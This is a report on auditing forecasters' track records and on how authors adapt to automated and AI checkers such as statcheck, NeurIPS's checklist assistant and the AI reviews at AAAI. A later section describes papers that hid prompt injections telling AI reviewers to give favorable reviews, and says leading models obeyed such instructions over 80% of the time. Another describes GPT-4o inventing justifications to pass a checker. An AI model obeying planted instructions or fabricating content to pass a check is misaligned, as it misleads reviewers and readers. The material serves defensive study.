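To check a published tally, the auditor first needs an independent list of what the forecaster predicted. Many forecasts appear in essays and reports without a probability or a clear deadline.

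In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested how well a language model could compile such a list. The consultancy Arb Research had spent about eight person-weeks auditing the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 a newspaper article by Asimov from which Arb had taken 14 predictions about technology. The model found 10 of them, or 71%, but the sample is so small that the Wilson interval runs from 45% to 88%.

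The model probably merged two of the four missing predictions, a space station and a return to the moon, with others about space. It may have left out the other two, on birth rates and population policy, because the prompt asked only for predictions about technology. As in Zhu's audit of safety frameworks, the count depends on how finely the auditor divides the text. The count also varied between runs, from 12 to 17 predictions for o1 and from 6 to 17 for the older GPT-4o.

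Claims may be harder to extract from short, informal texts. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) compared a list of claims compiled by people with claims that a model extracted from tweets about the US election. The model's list matched 190 of the 338 human-written claims (56%), including partial matches.

Models seem better at recognising which event a sentence refers to. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether sentences in the news cited the odds on a particular prediction market. Two people coded a sample of 303 items without seeing the model's answers. Of the cases the model accepted, one coder judged that it had chosen the right market in 97.6%, and the other in 96.2%. The sample was not designed to measure how many citations the whole process missed.

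For each forecast, the auditor should record the exact wording, the publication date, the deadline and any probability. The auditor needs the date to tell an honest update from a contradiction, and the original wording to check whether the forecaster later changed it.

### Deciding what happened

Resolving a forecast means deciding whether the event occurred. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke those ties.

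An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction. In the other two, the system answered a question that nobody could properly resolve, because the source named in the question had not published the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

This is a good result, though the system recognised only one of the three unresolvable questions in the sample. The Gemini agents alone would have rejected none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source. An auditor of real forecasts will meet many more unresolvable ones, because institutions seldom write forecasts to the standard that Bosse and colleagues applied. They kept only questions that a model rated "very certainly"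 possible to resolve, about one in nine of those they generated.

The agents had the most trouble with events that did not happen and that the press would not have covered if they had. A search would find news of a United States attack on Greenland, so finding none suggests there was no attack. But finding no report of five new names on a sanctions list doesn't show that nobody added them, so the agent has to query the list itself. Agents also struggled with search forms and long PDFs. One question was whether a government page had listed any grants during a certain period. Gemini looked at the current page and its "last updated" date, while Opus 4.5, with a suitable prompt, retrieved archived copies from the period.

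A model can also find the right facts and apply the wrong definition. The AI Prophecy Index, an anonymous website with AI-assisted verdicts, graded a forecast that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. It marked the forecast as confirmed because Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses together took in more than $270 billion. On that evidence, the right verdict was "unresolved", because most companies rent cloud computers for many purposes besides AI, and the site's own verdict includes the caveat that the technology companies may not report AI revenue separately.

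### Knowledge from after the forecast

A model has to know what happened later to resolve a forecast, but knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge how good the forecast was at the time. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement from the US Federal Reserve. The model doesn't need to infer from the statement that inflation is about to rise, because it can remember that inflation rose. Such a model may judge a lucky forecast to be insightful, or a reasonable one to be foolish.

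The problem is most serious when developers measure an AI forecaster's record by backtesting, which means asking it about past events as if they were still in the future. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways for the answers to leak:

- Search engines return later material even when the user sets a date limit. One page that claimed to be from January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated results can leak, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before the pandemic gave prominence to the city's virology institute.
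- A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o officially had a cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. It could have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit.
- The choice of questions can reveal the answer. If a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller could not yet know the outcome.

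They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another gave away the answer in this last way.

Human forecasters' records can have the same bias. Suppose an institution predicts that 20 things will happen by 2036, and four of them have happened by 2026. None of the other 16 can count as a miss until 2036, so a tally of resolved forecasts would show four hits out of four. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend testing forecasters only on questions for which every possible answer could already be verified. An auditor can apply the same rule by leaving out all 20 predictions until 2036.

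### Recomputing the published score

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. State of AI Report's *Predictions* gives the totals since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and reports a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Both figures are right:

33 / 69 ≈ 48%

(33 + 6.5) / 69 ≈ 57%

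Of the ten predictions for the latest year, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. That gives a rate of 20% if only full hits count, and 45% if each partial hit counts as half. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on earlier years, and the choice between the two formulas matters more than it used to.

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a justification for each verdict, so an auditor can check the grades as well as the total. A checker might flag the report's list of its "strongest calls" because one of them, a prediction of opposition to data centers, received only partial credit. An adjudicator would dismiss the flag because the list itself gives the grade and explains that the prediction had also forecast an effect on the 2026 election results.

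Generous rules for partial credit can raise a forecaster's reported accuracy. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, explains that Ray Kurzweil arrived at his claim of being 86% right by counting 12 predictions that were only roughly correct along with 115 correct ones, out of 147. Without the 12, the figure is 78%.

Hit rates also don't account for how hard the predictions were. About 71% of the questions in Bosse and colleagues' set had the answer no, so someone who always answered no would have been right about 71% of the time. The answer was no for almost all the questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, so correctly predicting such delays is weak evidence of skill.

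If the forecaster gave probabilities, the auditor should calculate the Brier score from the probabilities originally published. Someone who forecasts 40% and raises it to 90% just before the event happens would score 0.36 on the first figure and 0.01 on the second. WorldMonitor, a service that publishes AI forecasts of world events, promised that forecasts in its public ledger would keep their original probabilities forever. In October 2026 it disclosed that an audit had found that some forecasts were scored on a later probability and some were counted twice.

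### Forecasts missing from the record

A tally can be arithmetically correct and still mislead if the forecaster omits failures. Suppose an institution made 40 forecasts, half of them correct, and its scorecard leaves out 12 of the misses. The hit rate rises from 50% to 20 out of 28, or 71%. The scorecard is still internally consistent, so the auditor has to compare it with the independent list of forecasts. If the model that compiled the list found only 71% of forecasts, as in Spicer's pilot, the list would expose about eight or nine of the 12 omissions.

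Forecasters can also lose track of failures by repeating a failed forecast with a new date. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020) recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook predicted in 1961 that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Later editions repeated the analysis but moved the date, and by 1980 the textbook predicted it would happen between 2002 and 2012. Samuelson never acknowledged that the earlier predictions had failed. A reader with a single edition would see one forecast that was not yet due. Seeing the pattern requires comparing editions, as Zhu did with safety frameworks.

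A timestamp can prevent later editing. Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners, describes a procedure called Seal and Score, which records a forecast's hash in the Bitcoin blockchain to prove that the forecast existed when the hash was recorded. But this doesn't prevent omissions. Unless readers know how many forecasts were sealed, a pundit could seal ten conflicting ones and later reveal only the one that came true.

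Vague wording is the other common reason audits miss a failure. A post on the economics site Econlib criticised an editorial in The Economist that welcomed the Arab Spring and warned that the journey to democracy "may take decades". The editorial gave no measure of success, so not even the rise of ISIS could show it was wrong. Luu found the futurist John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. One of the State of AI Report's open predictions is listed simply as "AGI 2027", which nobody can grade without agreeing on what counts as artificial general intelligence. An auditor should report how many forecasts were too vague to resolve, since leaving them out would make an evasive forecaster's record look the same as a precise one's.

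### AI audits of real forecasters

Several people have used AI to grade real predictions. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, had GPT-5.1 read 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The model researched what had happened since and graded individual commenters from A to F, and a program combined the grades into a ranking. The audit cost about $58. Karpathy did not check a sample of the grades against human judgement.

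The commentator Vikram Mansharamani, in *AI Analyzes My Predictions*, asked a chatbot to assess eleven years of his own forecasts and published its answer unedited. The answer included the caveat that his annual lists looked five years ahead, which affects what counts as a miss. According to Feedbagel's *The Economist uses AI to audit the accuracy of its own predictions*, the magazine has also used AI to test the forecasts in its editorials. Grunberg, in *Prediction*, quotes the magazine's conclusion that its record was good when it was "moderately out-of-consensus" and worse for "more outlandish predictions". Neither Feedbagel's summary nor Grunberg's quotations give an error rate for the AI.

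No AI audit of a real institution's or commentator's forecasts appears to report how often the AI's verdicts were wrong. Spicer's pilot comes closest, and its model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found. Spicer had adjusted the prompt to bring the scores closer together, so agreement on a new text might be lower. Arb's scores also depend on judgement (an "ambiguous or near miss" gets one point), so a different score is not necessarily an error.

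The choice of whose record to check can also bias an audit. In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see?*, Spicer asked readers whose record to examine next. One replied that it would be easy to name the AI critic Gary Marcus, but only out of disagreement with him and an expectation that he would look bad. The reader suggested choosing people more or less at random.

An expert could measure the missing error rate by checking 100 of an AI's verdicts by hand. This would take only about 22 hours at the pace of Bosse and colleagues' expert, who needed an average of 13 minutes per question.

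## How authors adapt to a checker they know about

An audit can change what institutions publish. Authors who expect a checker may correct real errors, write in a form the checker cannot read, make weak or false content consistent, or address the AI reader directly to try to influence its verdict. Nearly all the evidence comes from science, where authors have had longer than AI companies to adapt to automated checks.

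### Correcting errors before publication

Between June 2023 and February 2024 the medical journal *Anaesthesia* emailed researchers whose randomised trials were under review to ask for the data on each patient. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports on 68 of these trials. For six trials (9%), the researchers told the journal, with no prompting beyond that email, that they had found errors in their own manuscripts. One group withdrew its paper without sending any data. There was no comparison group, so some of these researchers might have found their errors anyway.

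Authors who ran Google's PAT before a deadline also fixed errors, and inconsistencies fell at journals that use statcheck. Researchers have observed authors correcting errors more directly than the other three responses, and it is the response an auditor should want.

### Writing in a form the checker cannot read

Plagiarism checkers look for copied wording, and some authors have reworded copied text to get past them. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (Cabanac, 2022) gives examples such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Cabanac and others named these "tortured phrases" and built a public screening program that searches for them, so the rewording can now get a paper flagged. By October 2021 they had flagged 1,823 papers. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) puts the number at more than 18,000, of which journals had retracted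 about 2,900. Part of the growth probably reflects a longer list of known phrases. Neither count includes papers that were reworded carefully enough to avoid such phrases.

A marker can also stop working once people hear of it. In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overused, including "delve" and "intricate". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that these words became less frequent almost immediately in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favors but fewer people notice, kept rising. Geng and Trotta point out that the decline began too early to be explained by the new OpenAI model released that May, which other researchers had credited. TechRadar reports that in one survey "delve" appeared in 2.75% of abstracts in 2024 and 0.12% in 2026, though the 2026 data are incomplete. The models had also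 changed by then, so authors' caution may explain only part of the decline.

Neither example involves a contradiction. Statcheck skips many reporting formats, so an author could use one to hide a wrong p-value, but whether anyone has done so on purpose is conjecture.

### Making weak or false content consistent

NeurIPS, a large AI conference, requires authors to complete a checklist of 15 questions and justify each answer. In 2024 it offered them an optional assistant, running on GPT-4, that compared the answers with the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports that authors resubmitted the same paper to the assistant in 40 cases and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. In a survey, 14 authors said they would improve their justifications, and six said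 they would add details about their experiments, data or computing. The longer justifications may be better ones, so these changes are not evidence of gaming.

To test gaming directly, the researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications for 234 papers in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. After three rounds, scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. Some new justifications described hardware that the paper never mentioned, or gave a placeholder address for the code, and the assistant accepted them. If it had had to quote the passage supporting each justification, it could have caught the invented hardware.

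In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write AI papers about experiments that never took place. Three older OpenAI models reviewed them. The researchers set the pass mark so that the panel would accept about 32% of real papers, matching the 2025 acceptance rate at ICLR, another AI conference. The panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on their style, so the fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions. The study's headline figure of 82% comes from a slightly lower pass mark.

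The reviewers often noticed something wrong and approved the paper anyway. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers, depending on the style. The model o3 raised most of these concerns, yet it gave passing scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. Adding an integrity check to the review raised the share of papers flagged from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Half the papers in this test were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved.

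The next table shows how often each model flagged a paper as a fabrication risk, either as part of a full review or as its only task.

| Model | Full review, fabricated papers | Full review, real papers | Only task, fabricated papers | Only task, real papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82% | 45% | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 8% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 12% |

Even o3's full review would be of little use where fabrication is rare. If 2% of papers were fabricated, only about one in 28 of its flags would be correct. Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval for any paper with an integrity flag, so that a high overall score can't cancel the flag. They also recommend treating flags as reasons to check further rather than as accusations.

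These reviewers are old models that saw only the text, and a newer model wrote the papers. Today's models find many more errors, but a careful fabrication may not contain a contradiction.

False data in real papers also often pass statistical tests. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020), he reports finding false data in 73 of them, ranging from copied figures to incorrect calculations. He had also run a statistical test on each trial's summary of its patients at the start, and the result was unremarkable in 61 of the 73. This does not show that the authors were trying to pass the test.

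### Writing to influence an AI reviewer

In July 2025 the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv contained instructions to AI reviewers, hidden from human readers. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, according to the extract from the report that Schneier quotes in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports one more such paper. The instructions in all 18 papers were to give a favorable review. The true number is probably higher, since an author could remove the instructions before making the paper public.

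Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a trap only has to reveal that a reviewer used AI, whereas these instructions all favored the author. Many were nearly identical, so some authors may have copied them without much thought.

Nobody knows whether the hidden instructions changed any real decision. In an experiment that Lin cites, inserted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the model was asked for critical comments. An AI auditor is also told to look for faults, which may offer some protection, but one informal test is not enough to rely on.

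That July, ICML added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* page calling such instructions scientific misconduct, even where reviewers are forbidden to use AI. It compared them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept bribes. The organizers had found a handful of cases among accepted papers. With the conference about a week away, they did not revoke the papers' acceptance, but they reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board.

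The rules for 2026 are stricter. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, one hidden instruction is grounds for rejecting every submission by the same author, whether or not all the authors knew about it. Philosophy News quotes an author who added such an instruction without consulting the co-authors, and learned that it counted as misconduct when the conference rejected the paper. ICLR treats a hidden instruction as attempted collusion, and if it produces a favorable review, ICLR also holds the reviewer who used the AI responsible.

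ICML used the same technique on its reviewers, hiding instructions in submissions so that a review written by AI would probably contain a telltale mark. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them. A person checked every flagged review, and the organizers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

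The same study reports that in tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. An AI auditor running on one of those models might well have obeyed an instruction in the document it was auditing.

### Why a public checker becomes worse at detecting fraud

Suppose that 30% of fabricated reports and 5% of honest ones contain a contradiction that a certain checker can find. A flag then makes fabrication more likely, by an amount that depends on the ratio of the two rates:

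odds of fabrication after a flag = odds before × (share of fabricated reports flagged / share of honest reports flagged)

Here the ratio is 30/5, so a flag multiplies the odds by six. Now suppose the checker becomes public and everyone runs it before publishing. Honest authors correct their mistakes, fabricators remove their contradictions, and 1% of reports in each group still get flagged. The ratio is now 1/1, so a flag no longer changes the odds that a report is fabricated.

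The checker has still done some good. Only 1% of honest reports now have such an error, down from 5%, so their readers have better numbers. The fabricated reports look better but are no truer than before. This result fits the modest purpose Heathers (2025) gives consistency analysis in *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*, which is to adjust how much readers trust a paper rather than to find fraud.

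Some people never adapt. ICML's check was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and its organizers admit that it was easy to evade, yet it still caught hundreds of reviewers. A public checker can therefore keep catching careless people even after others have learned to evade it.

### How an AI lab could adapt

A lab can buy access to the same models an outside auditor uses and run them on a draft. Anthropic already has Claude review parts of its system cards. If such a review catches a caption that contradicts its table, readers benefit. But once labs do this routinely, a report without contradictions will show mainly that the lab ran the checker.

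A lab could also make its documents harder to contradict by replacing numbers with adjectives or moving a commitment to a document that fewer people read. Zhu found both kinds of change in an audit of safety frameworks, where Google DeepMind and xAI had each dropped a numerical limit.

These changes are compatible with adaptation but do not prove it. xAI dropped its limit after one of its models had exceeded it, which is suggestive, but a company that sincerely thought the limit did not apply to that model might also have rewritten the rule. A lab may also drop a number because nobody can measure it reliably, or because the test has become too easy. Labs cannot have been adapting to Zhu's audit, which came after the changes. If they were reacting to anyone, it was probably critics or lawmakers. California's fines give labs a reason to make less precise promises even if no auditor reads them.

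An internal document that gave the reason for a change would be stronger evidence. One could also compare how often labs drop numbers before and after a public audit, but with a dozen companies and few revisions each, the result would probably be inconclusive.

There seems to be no known case of an AI lab hiding instructions in a safety report. Doing so would be reckless because anyone can download and inspect the report.

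### Defences and their costs

The best defence is to audit the records behind the text. Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had individual patient data (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 for which he did not (2%). This gap arose partly because the journal at first requested data only from trials that looked suspicious. From early 2019 it routinely requested data from trials in the countries that submitted the most, and Carlisle still found false data in 59 of 137 (43%). However, these countries were not a random sample, and Carlisle alone decided what counted as false.

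Records take a long time to read. The median spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells, and in one trial Carlisle did not notice repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision. A model could do much of this work, but the auditor first has to get the records. In Bramley's study, 87% of authors supplied their data, probably because the journal was deciding whether to publish their papers. An outsider auditing an AI lab has no such power unless a law or contract provides it, and the lab's logs may contain trade secrets or users' conversations. Authors can also submit to another journal. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, most of them in other journals.

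Keeping dated copies takes much less work. The auditor should save all of a company's policies, because a commitment that has moved to another document will look deleted to someone who saved only the safety framework. The auditor also has to save the copies before anything changes, which means collecting documents that may never matter.

Varying the checks makes them harder to prepare for, but keeping them secret can damage trust. NeurIPS hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026 and declined to discuss them in detail, saying this would make them less effective. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the hidden text. He withdrew the objection after finding the same thing in a second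 paper.

An auditor can avoid this by publishing the method and keeping only the choice of claims unpredictable. Suppose a report has 400 claims, 8 of them false, and tracing a false claim to its records always exposes it. Tracing 40 claims chosen at random would catch at least one of the 8 about 57% of the time, and tracing 100 would do so about 90% of the time. The lab can know all of this in advance and still not know which claims to prepare. This approach requires extra tracing, and a small sample will often miss all the false claims.

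An AI auditor should treat a document's text as data, never as instructions. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document helps but is not enough, since even models with safeguards sometimes followed malicious instructions in Anthropic's tests. The auditor should also have no powers it does not need, such as sending messages or editing its own findings. Lin recommends screening for hidden text by comparing what the file contains with what a person sees on the page. This will raise some false alarms, because scanned documents often have an invisible text layer. A system card may also openly quote an attack as an example, which the auditor must be able to read without obeying. A person should check some of the passages the model did not flag, because a successful instruction would leave no flag to review.

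Scoring vagueness discourages labs from escaping contradictions by promising less. Suppose a policy contains 100 commitments, 40 of them precise enough for a later document to contradict, and an audit finds two contradictions. The next version has only 20 precise commitments and no contradictions. A count of contradictions alone would show an improvement, so the auditor should also report the number of precise commitments. Deciding which commitments are precise takes judgement, and the coders in Zhu's audit agreed least when they had to interpret vague sentences. Scoring vagueness could also tempt labs to add numbers that mean little.

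Zhu's proposal that companies list every material change, with its direction, would also make it harder to obscure changes with vague announcements. If a company claims that its list is complete, any material change it leaves out makes that claim false, whereas a general announcement about "sharpened" thresholds can be true whatever it omits. Companies would have more to write, and someone would still have to compare the list with both versions of the text.

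## How authors, reviewers and institutions respond to flags

On 23 August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, began posting results from the program statcheck for more than 50,000 psychology papers on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research. Each paper got its own entry, even if statcheck had found no errors, and its authors got an email. Motherboard called the project a glimpse of "an automated open data future". Hartgerink told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that he wanted psychology to benefit immediately.

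Many authors were annoyed or worried. In Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop described being emailed about a discussion of her work, only to find a comment reporting zero errors. Statcheck had flagged two results in another of her papers. She agreed this paper needed fixing because it left out a degree of freedom, but thought the p-values were probably right.

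Bishop also wanted to know how often the program was correct. She would accept 99% but not 90%. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* puts statcheck's overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, but an author who receives a flag needs to know the program's precision, meaning the share of its flags that are correct. In the default setting, precision was only 57%.

That October, the German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) objected that Hartgerink had screened papers without their authors' knowledge, that the authors could not verify the results, and that they had no chance to comment before the reports appeared. The society argued that a public flag damages a researcher's reputation even if it later proves false. It wanted authors to check flags before they were posted and PubPeer to remove false ones at once. It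 also wanted researchers to stop using statcheck, even in scientific articles, until they knew its error rates.

In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), the developers, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, answered that the PubPeer project was Hartgerink's own and that no diagnostic tool is perfectly accurate. As a reason for discussing errors in public, they said that no documented corrections had followed when they wrote to authors privately.

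Hartgerink (2016) replied separately two days later. He was rescanning the papers with a newer version of statcheck because the old one had misread a statistic in 151 of the 50,845 papers. He promised new reports to correct these false flags. He said authors could comment on PubPeer, though only after a report had appeared. One group learned from its report that it had given the wrong degrees of freedom and made a typing error, and one of its members called the report a "great service".

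The society was right that the checking should have come first. Hartgerink himself told Retraction Watch that people should always check statcheck's flags by hand, and a few authors had already traced flags to mistakes in the program. One reader suggested starting with 1,000 papers and posting only the reports with errors, then repeating this with larger batches, so that bugs would be found while they affected few people. The call to stop using statcheck altogether is harder to defend, because its developers had published error rates, though these were disputed, and measuring a program's accuracy requires running it.

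PubPeer asks for comments that are polite, neutral and based on verifiable facts. An automated report can easily meet that standard and still upset the author, because readers see the author's name beside an entry about possible errors.

### Statcheck before publication

A journal can avoid public accusations by running the check before publishing a paper. Since the beginning of 2017, the publisher PsychOpen has run it on every research article it accepts and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies.

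In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) tested whether such checks reduce errors. They compared two journals that had adopted statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. Their preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change. Both ordinary inconsistencies and those that affected statistical significance fell considerably more steeply at the journals with statcheck.

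The comparison journals make it unlikely that a general improvement in psychology explains the result. But journals were not randomly assigned to use statcheck. A journal that adopts it may also bring in other reforms or attract more careful authors, and with two journals in each group, these effects are hard to separate from statcheck's. Nuijten and Wicherts call the support "preliminary".

They also measured the outcome with statcheck. An author can remove a flag by correcting the error, by changing the correct number to match the wrong one, or by using a format the program can't read. Statcheck would count all three as improvements. A stronger test would have people compare a sample of the published statistics with the original data. An AI lab that ran a consistency checker on its drafts would need a similar test before claiming that its reports had become more accurate.

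### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, tried a much broader kind of checking in autumn 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores or recommendations. The AI reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

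The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked in stages:

1. A program converted each PDF to text, because the model had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.
2. The model examined the paper five times, looking in turn at its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when judging significance.
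3. It combined its findings into a draft review.
4. It reread the draft against the paper to find unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations.
5. It revised the review.

A smaller model then looked for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it picked out. The smaller model did not see the papers, so it could not check the reviews against them. The self-critique in the fourth stage did compare the review with the paper, but the model was critiquing its own draft and may have repeated some of its misreadings.

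To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 weaknesses in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review identified the planted weakness.

| Kind of weakness | Cases | Found with one prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
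| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The stages clearly helped, but the final review lost some of their findings. The significance stage found 53% of the significance weaknesses, while the final review included 45%. Biswas and colleagues give no false-positive rate, so these figures measure only recall. Many of the planted weaknesses were also matters of argument rather than contradictions.

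### What AAAI's authors and reviewers thought

The conference invited authors and committee members to rate both human and AI reviews and received 5,834 responses. Respondents scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table shows the largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Difference in average score |
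|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
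| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

Respondents thought the AI was better at finding technical errors but also made more of its own, which can easily happen in a long, thorough review. In written comments, they complained most often that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly, followed by complaints that it focused on trivial points and that its reviews were too long.

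Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, while 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

The figure for changed evaluations may be low because the AI's points were correct but minor, because committee members ignored important ones, or because they underestimated how much the reviews influenced their judgement. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions.

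The survey was also voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Authors completed only 575 questionnaires about the 22,977 AI reviews, and the committee's more than 28,000 members completed 1,434. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and the team that built the system ran the survey. The results are good evidence that many people welcomed the reviews, but weak evidence of opinion across the whole conference.

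### A randomised trial at ICLR

For its 2025 conference, ICLR tested an AI system that read submitted reviews and privately suggested improvements, which reviewers could ignore. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, reports on 44,831 reviews, about half of them randomly selected for feedback.

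Reviewers changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. The first percentage excludes reviews that the researchers selected for feedback but that received none, mostly because the system classified them as needing none. If reviewers changed none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4% (5,031 of 22,467), still more than twice the control rate. The feedback therefore almost certainly caused many of the changes.

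Reviewers adopted about 18% of the individual suggestions. Two AI researchers blindly compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews whose authors had adopted most of the suggestions, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. Papers with feedback on at least one review were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

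The trial's random selection makes it the best evidence that AI comments can change what reviewers write, but the changes mostly concerned clarity. The system rarely challenged a reviewer's understanding of the paper, because doing so required certainty and a quote of the relevant passage. The trial therefore can't show whether reviewers would accept a false claim that they had misread something.

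In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had used the tool and interviewed nine of them. In the survey, 78.4% said they had intended to revise their review, but only 56.9% said they had done so. Some thought the suggestions were redundant or only about wording, and one suggested "laziness" as the reason for not revising. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a rank correlation of −0.30), perhaps because their reviews needed less work or because they trusted the tool less.

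The survey's revision rate is about twice the trial's. Reviewers who had acted on the feedback may have been more eager to discuss it, and a reviewer of several papers could count as having revised after changing only one review. In either case, a survey of volunteers would have been a poor way to estimate how many reviews changed. The AAAI survey may have similar problems.

### Accepting wrong flags and ignoring right ones

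An adjudicator can accept an incorrect flag because the AI sounds convincing (over-reliance) or dismiss a correct one. Detecting either mistake requires knowing which flags are correct.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate, and compared their answers with high-quality labels. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%.

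The researchers then tried ten ways of showing people the AI's work on those difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing only the search results and selected evidence helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people shown this evidence decided the rest.

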